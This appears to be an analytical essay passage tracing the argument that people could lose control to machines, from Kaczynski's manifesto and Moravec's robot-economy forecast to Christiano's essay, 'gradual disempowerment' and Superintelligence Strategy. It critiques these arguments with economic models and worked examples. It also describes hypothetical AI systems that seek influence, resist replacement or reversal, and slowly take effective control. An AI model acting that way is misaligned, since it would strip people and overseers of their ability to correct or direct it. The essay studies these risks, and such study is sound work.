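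Moen's main objection is that Kaczynski gives almost no weight to the benefits of technology, such as the vaccines, antibiotics, sewers and artificial fertiliser that have more than doubled average life expectancy since the late eighteenth century. Moen traces this to an unstated value judgement. Kaczynski admits that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against disease, but says they could accept the risk "stoically". He does not allow the same answer for people who feel powerless against a bureaucracy, because he thinks society has imposed that problem on them. This judgement biases his comparison of pre-industrial and modern life against technology from the start.

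Moen also objects to Kaczynski's assumption that industrial society must lead either to extinction or to something like Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where the authorities keep people contented and unfree. Kaczynski offers no argument that these are the only possibilities. The assumption also conflicts with his later claim that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable length of time.

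Kaczynski conceded that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. Scientists estimate that factory-made nitrogen fertiliser helps to feed nearly half of humanity, or about four billion people today. Kaczynski had compared switching off the machines to suicide to show that people would be trapped, but six paragraphs later he recommended doing much the same thing.

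Kaczynski argued in his defence that the system might collapse anyway, and that a later collapse would be worse because the system would be larger. This justifies acting early only if a collapse is very likely, and he admits at the start of the manifesto that the system may survive. In the worked illustration, the loss from switching off also grows with time, from 6 percent in year 3 to 66 percent in year 10. These figures are a reason to delegate less and to keep people in practice, both of which can be done without anyone starving.

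Moen does accept Kaczynski's worry that people cannot foresee what an invention will lead to, just as nobody knew that the printing press would help bring about the Reformation. Moen also accepts that groups that hold back from using a technology may lose out to groups that use it, but notes that this problem also undermines Kaczynski's conclusion, because a country that kept its industry would have a great advantage over countries that gave theirs up.

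Moen prefers the proposals of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who want more research on threats to human survival, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also favours more surveillance, and using social and perhaps biological methods to make people more cooperative. Unlike research and stronger institutions, these measures would strengthen the techniques that a small elite could use to control everyone else, which is the danger in Kaczynski's second scenario.

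Even some opponents of industry saw no value in Kaczynski's campaign. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, Fulano (1996) expected industrialism to destroy itself and wrote that this would not require "puny bombs and manifestos".

### From Ellul to Wired

Kaczynski took most of his ideas about technology from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) established this from decades of letters and from copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI found in Kaczynski's cabin. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul argued that modern societies adopt the most efficient method in every field almost automatically, so that people believe they are making choices that are actually determined by efficiency. Fleming traces Kaczynski's concept of the power process to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist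 Martin Seligman.

Ellul did not share Kaczynski's conclusion. The two men corresponded, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. The Society Pages describes him as a theologian who wrote about religion as well as technology.

The fear of dependence on machines is older than either man. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to" machines, and satirically proposed destroying them all. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar calculates that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. George Dyson used the letter's title for a 1997 book.

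Readers have disagreed about how much Kaczynski added. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the manifesto "a carefully reasoned, artfully written paper", praise that Moen considers exaggerated. Kaczynski's biographer Alston Chase thought its message was "ordinary and unoriginal" (quoted in al-Gharbi, 2023). If Chase is right, people can discuss the argument without treating it as Kaczynski's discovery.

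In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil reprinted only three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs. Elsewhere he imagines a conversation with a reader called Molly, who is uncomfortable with a murderer as a spokesman. Kurzweil answers that he is glad Kaczynski is in prison. He adds that people react to terrorism in more than one way, and that they partly wonder whether a more moderate version of the terrorist's views might be legitimate.

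Joy found it difficult to admit any merit in the passage, but he wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument" and that he felt compelled to confront it. In a note on the newspapers' decision to publish, he agreed with David Gelernter, who had survived one of the bombs. Gelernter called the decision a "tough call" and said he would have advised against publication, though he acknowledged that it had led to the arrest.

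Kurzweil delayed naming the author, which let readers judge the reasoning first. But his extract stops at paragraph 174, so the friends to whom Joy showed the book read about dependence and the elite without seeing the case in which AI fails or the call to destroy industrial society. Anyone who agreed with the passage before turning the page had accepted a warning without endorsing what Kaczynski wanted to do about it.

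Others have adopted Kaczynski's conclusion as well as his warning. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming on a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. AI researchers later developed the argument about dependence, without the call to destroy industry, under the name "gradual disempowerment".

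## Hans Moravec's forecast that robot industries would price humans out

Soon after the Kaczynski passage, Joy quoted one from Hans Moravec's *Robot*, which he found "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Both men thought machines could displace people without a war or a revolt. Kaczynski expected people to hand over decisions because machines would decide better, while Moravec expected robot companies to outbid people for what they need to live, even if people handed over nothing.

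### Competition for matter, energy and space

Moravec imagined a completely free market in which automated companies compete for raw materials, power and land. A company that gets more of these can grow faster than its rivals. Robots make more from them than people can, so their companies can pay more. Prices rise until people cannot afford food or a place to live. Moravec wrote that the companies would do this "incidentally"; they would not intend any harm.

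People might avoid the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described by refusing to let machines make their decisions, but this would do little to protect them from high prices. A village that never bought a robot would still have to pay for fuel and rent in a market where robot companies were bidding. Villagers who owned their land would be safer, and would grow richer on paper as its price rose, so the danger depends heavily on who owns property.

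Moravec (1993) had earlier described a different problem in *The Age of Robots*. He expected the prices of food and manufactured goods to plummet. He argued that people in service jobs ultimately earn their money from people who work in farming and industry. If robots took over farming and industry and bought nothing, those wages would stop, and warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. He called this a "ridiculous extreme", since shareholders would still receive dividends and spend them.

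The two forecasts are compatible. Robots could make clothes almost free while their companies' demand for land made rent unaffordable.

### Taxes, votes and robot law

In 1993, Moravec suggested delaying this outcome by taxing robot companies and paying out the money through the American social security system, which would lower the retirement age "towards birth" as the money came in. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

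Moravec expected voters to protect these payments, because robots would have no vote. Lawmakers would also require companies to build corporate law into their robots' software, so that the robots would have no wish to cheat. But communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away, and companies competing for customers would learn to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not explain why companies would not also manipulate how these people voted.

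In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt asked Moravec what would happen if robot companies looked for loopholes and evaded their taxes. Moravec proposed that law-abiding companies suppress the rogues. Platt said the system still seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed that it was.

Moravec thought the arrangement would eventually fail in space. Companies would move research to the asteroids, where there were plenty of materials and no regulators. If a company went bankrupt, its machines would keep operating without an owner, compete with one another and improve quickly. He expected them to eventually seek the Earth's resources, and he did not think humanity would last long after that.

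### Why Moravec accepted succession

Moravec told Platt he did not consider this a demise. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he said, and they would not mean human extinction any more than children mean the extinction of their parents. As a schoolboy he had asked at what point a person would stop being human if someone replaced that person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. He never found such a point, so he saw no reason humanity had to remain biological. He also thought a comet, an ice age or a disease would eventually destroy people who stayed as they were.

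Joy rejected the comparison with children, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Moravec's argument is most persuasive for someone whose mind moves gradually into a machine, because that person's memories might survive. It is much less persuasive for a tenant who loses a home to a robot company, because the company preserves nothing of the tenant. Even if the robots were our children, people could be proud of them and still object to being evicted by them.

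Moravec also believed that nobody could stop the process. He compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". When Platt asked about people who did not want this future, Moravec said they would get used to it. Danny Hillis later gave Joy a similar answer.

### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec supported his forecast with an example from natural history. He wrote that ten million years ago, when sea separated the Americas, South America was full of marsupials, including equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. After the Isthmus of Panama rose, he wrote, placental mammals from the north took "only a few thousand years" to eliminate almost all of them.

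Some of this was wrong from the start, because South America's deer-like animals were placentals too. The "tigers" were sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials, and one was sabre-toothed and weighed nearly 120 kilograms.

The losses also took far longer than Moravec thought. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, analysed about 20,000 fossil finds and estimated that the number of native South American genera (groups of closely related species) fell by 52 percent during the Pliocene, which lasted from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago. Contact also began gradually. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, found evidence of plants and animals crossing as early as 23 million years ago, and continuously from about 15 million, long before the isthmus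 closed about 3 million years ago.

Competition is an unlikely cause of the decline of South America's native predatory mammals, the sparassodonts. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) dates the start of their decline to about 17 million years ago. The first northern carnivores, raccoon relatives that ate plants as well as meat, arrived some ten million years later. Cats, dogs and weasels came only after the sparassodonts had died out. The decline matched the loss of prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, but not the number of rival predators.

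Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) concluded in *No evidence for niche competition* that the southern sabre-tooth probably never met its northern counterparts. This finding is less secure because they had only 20 fossil records of the southern animal.

Northern predators may still have harmed the native plant-eaters. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that these animals were easy prey because they had not evolved alongside cats and dogs. Courthouse News quoted Søren Faurby, one of the team, as saying that northern carnivores "appear to be more efficient predators than marsupials". But predation is a poor model for companies outbidding their customers. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo, who led the study, called the familiar story of less competitive southern mammals "oversimplified". More than 100 species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the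 Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

The example therefore gives little support to Moravec's claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". It fits better with Kevin Kelly's view, which he put to Moravec at Stanford, that new species rarely replace old ones. Moravec made a stronger comparison in the same passage, to what humans have done to countless species. Farmers who clear a forest for palm oil, for example, harm the orangutans in it without bearing them any grudge. But orangutans cannot own the forest, sell their labour or vote, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to people who can.

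### A robot that costs two dollars an hour

An example with invented numbers shows how people could still sell their labor but earn too little to live on. Suppose a robot costs $2 an hour to hire and cleans rooms as fast as a person. No employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour for cleaning, but someone who works eight hours a day needs $5 an hour to pay for food and housing.

The robot can also check 100 circuit boards in an hour, while the person can check only ten. An hour of cleaning therefore leaves 100 boards unchecked if the robot does it, but only ten if the person does. So the person should clean and the robot should check boards, even though the robot is at least as good at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage. It raises the person's possible pay from 20 cents an hour for checking boards to $2 for cleaning.

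But $2 an hour is not a living wage. The person needs $40 a day but earns $16 in eight hours, and would have to work 20 hours a day to earn enough. Case (2000) predicted in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's book, that most labourers would become "unemployable at any wage". That is slightly too strong, since an employer would hire this person at $1.90.

The result could change if robots were scarce. Companies that wanted them for more valuable work might bid their price up to $8 an hour, and a human cleaner could then charge almost as much. This would last only until factories built enough robots to bring the price down again. Robots might also make food and housing so cheap that a person needed only $1 an hour, and then $2 would be comfortable.

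Moravec expected the cost of living to rise instead, but robots need energy and materials too. If all prices double, the robot costs $4 and the person needs $10. At either price level, a wage that matches the robot's cost is too low for the person to live on, because a human worker uses two and a half times as many resources as a robot to do the same job. Biology may make that hard to change. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Crops turn at most about 1 percent of sunlight into food, while solar panels turn about 20 percent into electricity, so the land that feeds one person could supply a machine with at least 2,000 watts.

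### Owning robots or taxing them

The cleaner is short by $24 a day. Suppose each robot works around the clock and earns its owner 10 cents an hour after costs. Ten robots would then bring in $24 a day, so a cleaner who owned ten could live without a raise. If there were 100 robots for every person, a 10 percent tax on their profits would provide $24 a day for each person. The required tax rate falls as the number of robots grows, which is why Moravec thought governments could support people "in high style".

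Moravec's model was the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do much of the labour and citizens receive free education, health care and undemanding jobs. In his comparison, robots are the foreign workers and humans are the citizens. But Gulf citizens depend on their rulers choosing to share the oil money, and the foreign workers get little of it. Norway's oil fund, which parliament oversees, would be a safer model for sharing the income from robots.

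*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models an economy in which machines have replaced all human labour. Without redistribution or wider ownership, it predicts unemployment, social instability and a collapse in demand. The collapse in demand is the least certain, because owners could spend their profits on themselves or on building more robots, and the economy could keep growing while most people had no part in it.

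### Economists on wages after full automation

Moravec misjudged the job market of his own time. He told Platt in 1995 that European unemployment was around 15 percent and would never come down. The rate in the European Union was nearer 11 percent, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6 percent. Workers displaced by earlier machines could usually move to tasks that machines could not do. Economists have recently studied what would happen if few or no such tasks were left.

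In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, which corresponds to the $2 in the example. Restrepo expects companies to automate all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, but they may leave some other work to people because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. For this reason, much of today's work "may never be automated", Restrepo writes in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). Case made a similar observation in 2000 about jobs "not worth building a machine to perform".

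In Restrepo's model, workers' share of national income falls towards zero, but their wages need not fall. Suppose wages add up to 60 in an economy of 100. If the economy grew to 10,000 and wages stayed the same, the workers' share would drop from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. Workers could still buy as many manufactured goods as before, or more if prices fell. But nobody can make much more land, and the owners of computers would have over 200 times as much money to bid for it. Moravec's argument could therefore hold for housing even if nobody's wage fell.

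Other models show how much depends on whether AI can fully replace people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a measure called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily employers can switch between human workers and AI. More AI lowers wages only if

*σ* > 1/*α*

where *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If *α* is one third, a common assumption, *σ* must exceed 3, which is higher than existing estimates. Below that level wages rise, although a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. But Moravec was describing robots that could do every job, which would make *σ* infinite, and wages in the model then fall. Estimates from an economy where AI still needs human help cannot rule that out.

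*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens near full automation, as the share of tasks that require people shrinks towards zero. Even then, total pay need not collapse if AI makes the remaining human work much more productive, or if capital accumulates fast enough. For instance, if people are left with a hundredth as many tasks but each pays a hundred times as much, total pay stays the same. This does not protect the cleaner in the earlier example, because the robot can do everything the cleaner can.

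Matthew Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 33 percent within 20 years and 67 percent within a century, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). He reasoned that a large increase in AI labour would make each additional worker less valuable. Such estimates depend mostly on a judgement about when AI will be able to replace people entirely, and that judgement has to come from outside these models.

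### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, restated the competitive argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Moravec had explained why robot companies would outbid people, and Hendrycks added an account of which AI systems would spread. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread, and he argued that AI meets all three conditions because developers copy and modify the systems that succeed. He argued that companies and armies under pressure would favour systems that gain influence and resist being replaced, so selfish traits would become common even if nobody wanted them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process is closer to the domestication of animals, since people choose which systems to copy and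 can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile dogs. They agreed that AI systems could become dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, which is what Moravec expected of the bankrupt company's machines in space. Their objection is convincing as long as buyers can tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient, a problem dog breeders did not face.

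## Gradual disempowerment: the dependence argument in AI research since 2019

Moravec and Hendrycks described machines that outcompete people. Since 2019, other AI researchers have studied how people could lose control of their institutions by using machines that mostly follow instructions, which is closer to the problem Kaczynski described. This work began with two short essays and got the name "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025.

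### Two essays of 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the idea of structural risk in February 2019, using the European railways before the First World War as their historical example. Armies planned to mobilise by train on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise halfway. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as intended and many of the decisions were defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

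Zwetsloot and Dafoe found similar pressure behind an apparent accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Replacing one engineer would not have removed that pressure, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted remedies that change everyone's incentives together. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can sometimes do this.

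A month later the OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In his first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can measure safety, so a program trained to reduce the count might discourage victims from reporting crimes. The more powerful the program, the further the count can drift from what people care about. Kaczynski had written that machine decisions would bring "better results" without saying by what measure. In Christiano's scenario, the results are better by whatever measure people used in training.

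In his second scenario, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, much as markets and ecosystems favour greedy competitors. Hendrycks later made a similar argument about selection.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questioned whether the first scenario was likely enough to worry about. In the comments under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a world would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that tried to do what they wanted, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo those harms, they would soon lose nearly all control.

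Christiano conceded that the slow phase might last only a year or so. He focused on it because it was the last period when anyone could prevent the disaster. He also said that in his median forecast, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to end their dependence on AI. The first, which Kaczynski also gave, is that they would have no other way to get the work done. The second is that AI systems would by then be doing almost everything in the world, would not want people to reverse the change, and could stop them. A society that depends on a power grid has only the first problem, because a grid does not resist being replaced.

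### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues start *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with a more basic question than Christiano or Kaczynski do, which is why economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

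In the economy, the same people are both workers and consumers. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A nurse can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because a hospital needs her work.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police and the army reasonably content, since they can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. This need is weaker in countries that live on oil money, so their rulers can pay off the people who matter most to them and give less attention to everyone else.

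Culture depends on people to carry it. A cruel ideology can spread for a long time, but one that destroys its own followers eventually has none left to spread it. Brown and Duguid had made much the same point about viruses that kill their hosts too quickly.

This account overstates how much being needed protects people. Slave owners in the American South depended heavily on their slaves' labour, and used whips and patrols to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states built schools because they depended on their citizens, but Paglayan found that rulers often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach obedience. People benefit from being useful mainly when they can withhold their labour, as when workers leave or strike, or soldiers refuse to shoot. The argument still works with that correction, because someone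 whose labour has no value gains nothing by withholding it.

### What changes when AI does the work

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace people under ordinary market pressure. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that does not. Software can be copied in minutes, while an expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages and provide safe conditions when they hire people, but have no comparable obligations when they use software. Expectations of automation add a less obvious pressure. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will study it, and a few years later there will be fewer good translators to hire, even if the software has not improved as much as the students feared.

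People could lose influence without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems make most of the decisions about what to produce. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food, the outcome Moravec had forecast. Early prosperity would not reliably show which outcome is coming. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

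An example with invented numbers shows how the state's interests could change. Suppose it costs a government $200,000 to educate a child, and that education adds $1 million to the child's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $300,000, so even a ruler who cares nothing for children gains $100,000 per child. If AI does most of the work and education adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $170,000 per child. The schools may stay open, but they would then depend on voters wanting them.

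A government with automated surveillance and weapons would also need fewer people to carry out repression, so fewer could refuse its orders, and it might stop protests before people gathered. Laws could become too long and complex for anyone to use without an AI to interpret them.

The argument about culture is harder to assess. AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, and programs can write songs and articles for each person. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence on the countries around them.

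Their example of culture that spreads easily through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Conversations with it were posted all over the internet, later models were trained on them, and a few lines of text could make another company's model behave like Sydney. But people still did much of the spreading, since journalists and amused users made Sydney famous. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. This makes it much harder to tell when a culture has stopped serving people than when they can no longer pay the rent.

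### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems cannot be relied on to restrain one another. If companies stop paying wages, for example, the state can tax the companies and send everyone a cheque. But this moves the problem to the state, because citizens then depend on the government for their income and the government no longer depends on them for taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they have no wages to fall back on and no taxes to withhold.

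Industries can also influence the governments that regulate them. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway politicians and public opinion. An industry that earned most of a country's income could do far more of this, and might use the resulting laws to grow further. This could happen without any AI system planning it, because companies lobby for their profits and states compete for military advantage, as they do today.

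Whether this process would run away depends on its strength, which nobody has measured. Suppose that each loss of human influence in one system leads to a further loss *k* times as large in the others. An initial loss of 1 unit then grows to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

if *k* is less than 1. When *k* is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and when *k* is 0.9, it is 10. Only when *k* reaches 1 does the loss continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *k* is above zero. Their conclusion, an "effectively irreversible" loss, requires it to be close to 1 or higher. It could even be negative for a while, since workers who lose their jobs may vote for strict limits on AI.

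### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Most research on AI safety tries to make each system do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that society could drift away from human interests even if this succeeded. Suppose that a landlord's AI finds the highest rent tenants will pay, an employer's AI cuts the wage bill, and a ministry's AI reduces spending. A tenant could lose a job and a benefit in the same month and still owe that rent, even though every AI did what its owner wanted. This is structural risk in the sense of the 2019 essay, because no system malfunctioned and nobody intended the harm.

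In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines an AI that acts in the best interests of all humanity and knows better than people do whom they should marry and what work would suit them. People who decide for themselves get worse results, so they stop deciding and lose the skill. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which an American court appoints a guardian for an adult who cannot manage alone.

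Krook's version is the closest of the recent ones to the first part of Kaczynski's passage, because people hand over decisions only because the machine's are better. It also depends heavily on the value judgement that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Krook assumes this from the start and supports it with the old claim that some slaves were happy, which nobody now accepts as a defence of slavery. The analogy is weak because someone who follows good advice about dinner can ignore it tomorrow, whereas a slave could not leave. The comparison with conservatorship is better. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge ended the conservatorship that had controlled Britney Spears's affairs for 13 years, but if all of humanity were under a guardian, no outside court could hear an appeal.

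### "Erosion of control"

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a long paper on national security published in March 2025, gives the dependence argument half a page. Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", they describe companies that must let AI make decisions because their competitors do. AI first writes emails, then runs departments, and finally manages supply chains that no person could follow. They argue that armed forces face the same pressure, since one without AI would lose to one with it.

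Much of the wording in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper is close to that of Kaczynski's manifesto. Kaczynski wrote that as society and its problems become "more and more complex", people will let machines make "more and more of their decisions". Hendrycks and colleagues expect the economy to grow "more and more complex" and people to hand AI "more and more critical decisions". He thought that turning the machines off would amount to suicide, and they expect halting them to "cut off the source of our livelihoods". He denied that machines would seize power, and they write that AI's power "does not stem from any outright seizure". Both passages end with machines in "effective control". Their phrase "series of small, apparently sensible decisions" also resembles Joy's description of advances as "individually sensible".

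Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing enormous harm. The comparison shows dependence but not loss of control, because engineers still decide how the grid runs. Their description of people who "lose the skills needed to reassert command" is more important because it concerns loss of control.

### The versions compared

The table separates the two branches of the manifesto's argument, because the modern versions draw on different ones.

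| Version | What drives the handover | Must machines be better at everything? | Who loses | Why people cannot go back | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, machines decide | Machine decisions bring better results | Assumed, though the decisions that run society would be enough | Everyone | Switching off would be like suicide | Destroy industrial society |
| Manifesto, an elite decides | The elite no longer needs workers | Assumed | Everyone outside the elite | Most people's work has no value | Destroy industrial society |
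| Christiano | Machines achieve what people can measure | No | Everyone | AI systems do most of the work and resist | Solve alignment |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, states and cultures compete | No, but better or cheaper in most roles | Ordinary people, and eventually leaders too | Institutions no longer need people | Measure and protect human influence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Those who refuse AI fall behind | No, speed and cost may be enough | Workers, managers and governments | Essential services depend on AI and skills fade | Loyal AI, forecasts, shares of computing power |

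Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state resembles Kaczynski's second branch much more than his first. In both accounts, the danger begins when those in power stop needing everyone else's work. Kaczynski called the masses "superfluous", and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less reason to educate people, listen to them or fear them.

The modern version adds an explanation of what has protected people so far. Kaczynski thought the outcome depended on the elite's character, whereas Kulveit and colleagues explain why even an ordinary government that meant no harm would have less reason to serve its citizens. Their argument also doesn't require an elite that stays in charge. Ministers who ask AI what to legislate, how to draft it and what the existing law means may decide very little, even if they still sign everything. Finally, they treat the economy, the state and culture as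 connected, so that a remedy in one can cause trouble in another. Kaczynski didn't need such an analysis because he wanted to destroy the whole system at once.

### Descent or coincidence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, certainly took the dependence argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) from Kaczynski's manifesto. He names Kaczynski, mentions his victims, and reprints the paragraph about drifting into dependence. He applies it to a superintelligence that shares human values, which most safety researchers would consider a success, and argues that people could then be "either protected or respected, but not both". His use of the passage anticipates the 2025 claim that alignment is not enough, but he offers it as a warning and does not explain how institutions would change.

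Kulveit and colleagues cite neither Kaczynski nor Joy. Their references include Christiano, Hendrycks, and work by economists and political scientists on automation and oil states. They also quote a 2023 paper in which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until none has any reason to keep people alive. Critch later estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity dies out through this sort of industrial automation, a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument differs from the manifesto's in both starting point and structure, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence, or at most the result of indirect influence through many other writers.

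*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to judge. It does not cite Kaczynski or Joy either, and where it describes competitors outpacing people who refuse to use AI, it cites Hendrycks's 2023 paper. The shared phrases and similar order of the steps make it plausible that Hendrycks or a co-author knew the manifesto's passage, which Kurzweil, Joy and Yampolskiy had all reprinted. But "effective control" is a common legal phrase, and people describing the same sequence of events are likely to choose some of the same words.

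The argument's truth doesn't depend on where researchers got it. But if they reached it independently, by drawing on economics and political science, that is slight evidence in its favour, because they were less likely to have copied Kaczynski's mistakes.

### Whether AI could defend the people it serves

Shulman's objection to Christiano also applies to the later versions. If AI does what its users want, and users do not want to lose influence, they can ask it to help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this objection and propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with the pace of automated business.

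The quality of a person's AI delegate may depend on what that person can afford. A tenant with a free assistant would face a property company with a far more expensive one, much as a tenant without a lawyer now faces a company that has one. Even equally capable delegates might cancel each other out, like opposing lawyers in a lawsuit that leaves both sides poorer.

The objection is stronger if AI can help people reach agreements. In the earlier example, 1,000 people all end up worse off by delegating decisions, and no single person could arrange a limit. AI assistants might arrange one if they could negotiate with one another quickly and check that everyone kept the bargain. Kulveit and colleagues list tools for "collective cooperation and bargaining" among their own proposals. People would have to agree on a limit while they still had something to bargain with, so the disagreement with Shulman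 is largely about timing.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI to owe its user the duties that a lawyer or trustee owes a client, including loyalty and honest information. This would prevent some abuses, but a loyal adviser to a company would still recommend replacing the staff. They also want AI to forecast the long-term effects of decisions. People would then depend on AI to judge whether they depended on it too much, though they could check its old forecasts against what happened.

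They place these measures in the part of their strategy on national competitiveness, where they also urge governments to spread AI through the armed forces. They attribute the erosion of control to competition. They do ask that people approve the most serious attacks, but warn that approval could become a reflexive click of "accept".

### Votes and property

A more common objection is that people would keep their legal power. They could still vote, and many would own shares in the companies that used AI.

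Pensioners show that a group can do well without being needed. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners rely on younger people who are needed, who run the elections and the courts, and who expect to be old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners would lose that support.

On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. Owning land did not give them control of industrial capital. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats stayed rich for generations. People who start with no shares are in a weaker position than the aristocrats, who at least had wealth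 to lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a government tie a portion of the country's AI computing power to a key for each citizen. Only that citizen could switch the portion on or lease it out. Citizens who objected to a policy could withhold their portions, as workers withhold labour in a strike. This is better than a cash payment, which a government can stop. The scheme has the usual difficulties of a strike, because most people might lease their portions to the same few companies and need the income. A government could also build data centres that no citizen's key controlled, so the proposal would need a law against that and people with the power to enforce it.

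### Keeping a way back

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI safeguards might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever recovering it. Neither dependence nor a long interruption of control is enough, nor is a failure to recover by a certain date.

They treat gradual loss as a separate part of the total risk, because it can happen without a disaster. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q* the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one, and *G* the chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe. The total risk is

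*P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *G*

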